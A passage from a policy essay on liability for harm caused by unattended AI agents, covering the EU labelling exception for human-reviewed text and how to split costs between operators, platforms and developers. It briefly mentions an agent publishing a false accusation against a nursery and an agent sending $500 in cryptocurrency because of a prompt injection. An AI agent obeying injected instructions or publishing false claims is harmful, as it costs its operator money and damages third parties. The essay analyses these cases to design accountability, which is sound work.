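A deployer doesn't have to label text on a matter of public interest if a person has reviewed it or had editorial control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. Under the European Commission's standard for this review, someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a quick approval doesn't count. The name or function of whoever is responsible should be easy to find, along with their contact details. The exception no longer applies if an AI makes a substantive change after the review.

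Clicking "approve" on a post after a brief look would therefore not be enough, and neither would a review by a second model like those Anthropic and OpenAI use to check actions. If an agent writes 50 posts a day that fall under the rule, and checking the facts in each takes ten minutes, the operator would have to spend more than eight hours a day checking posts to avoid labelling them.

Labeling every post takes almost no effort, so nearly every operator of an unattended agent will prefer to do that. This makes sense if the aim is to inform readers, but it gives operators hardly any reason to read what their agents publish. A label may make some readers doubt the accusation against the nursery, but it doesn't correct the accusation or pay for lost sales. Breaking Article 50 can lead to a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, but the nursery would receive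 none of it.

### Who should bear the cost

The case for making the operator pay is straightforward. The operator decided to run the agent, chose its tasks and permissions, and gets whatever benefit it brings. Only the operator knows that an agent has access to hospital appointments or has instructions to post more often. A clear rule would also help an injured person, who would have to sue only one party.

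The main objection is that operators can't control everything their agents do, and some are victims themselves. In Tech Policy Press, Laura MacCleery argues that people who gave OpenClaw access to their accounts made a reasonable choice and did not consent to hidden instructions from strangers. She asks who is liable when an agent sends someone $500 in cryptocurrency because of a prompt injection. Moltbook's terms would make the operator responsible. That seems harsh on someone who followed the normal setup instructions, but less so on someone who gave the agent a wallet and let it read a public feed all day.

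Making only the operator pay also gives weak incentives. If victims recover their losses in one case out of ten, an operator whose agent causes $1,000 of damage can expect to pay about $100, so the operator has little reason to spend 50 minutes a day reading posts.

Platforms and developers can prevent far more harm than operators can, with much less work. OpenClaw could require approval for public posts by default, and Moltbook could tell agents never to publish facts about their operators without asking. Either change would apply even to operators who never open a settings page. If the companies had to pay for some of the harm, they would have more reason to make such changes.

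But holding the companies fully liable would have serious drawbacks. A small foundation that gives its software away might stop distributing it. A platform that had to pay for every false accusation would probably remove true ones too, because it couldn't investigate each complaint. A nursery that really did sell diseased plants could then silence its critics by complaining. The companies also can't see what a particular operator has told an agent to do.

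Dividing the cost by fault avoids the worst of these problems, and AB 316 allows it. The operator should pay most of the damages if it ignored a warning, and the platform should if its own instructions caused the harm. But the injured person may have to wait while several defendants blame each other, and a court can't divide fault fairly without records of what each did.

It would be better to let the injured person claim the full amount from the operator, who could then recover a share from any company whose instructions or unsafe defaults contributed. The nursery would then not have to work out how a heartbeat file interacts with a language model. The injured person would still go uncompensated if the operator had no money or couldn't be found. When the operator can't be found, a platform that invites agents without verifying who runs them could reasonably be required to pay instead. Moltbook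 would then have a strong reason to verify who runs its unclaimed agents, or to stop those agents from posting. An ordinary gardening forum, which never invited agents and can't always recognise them, should not have the same duty.
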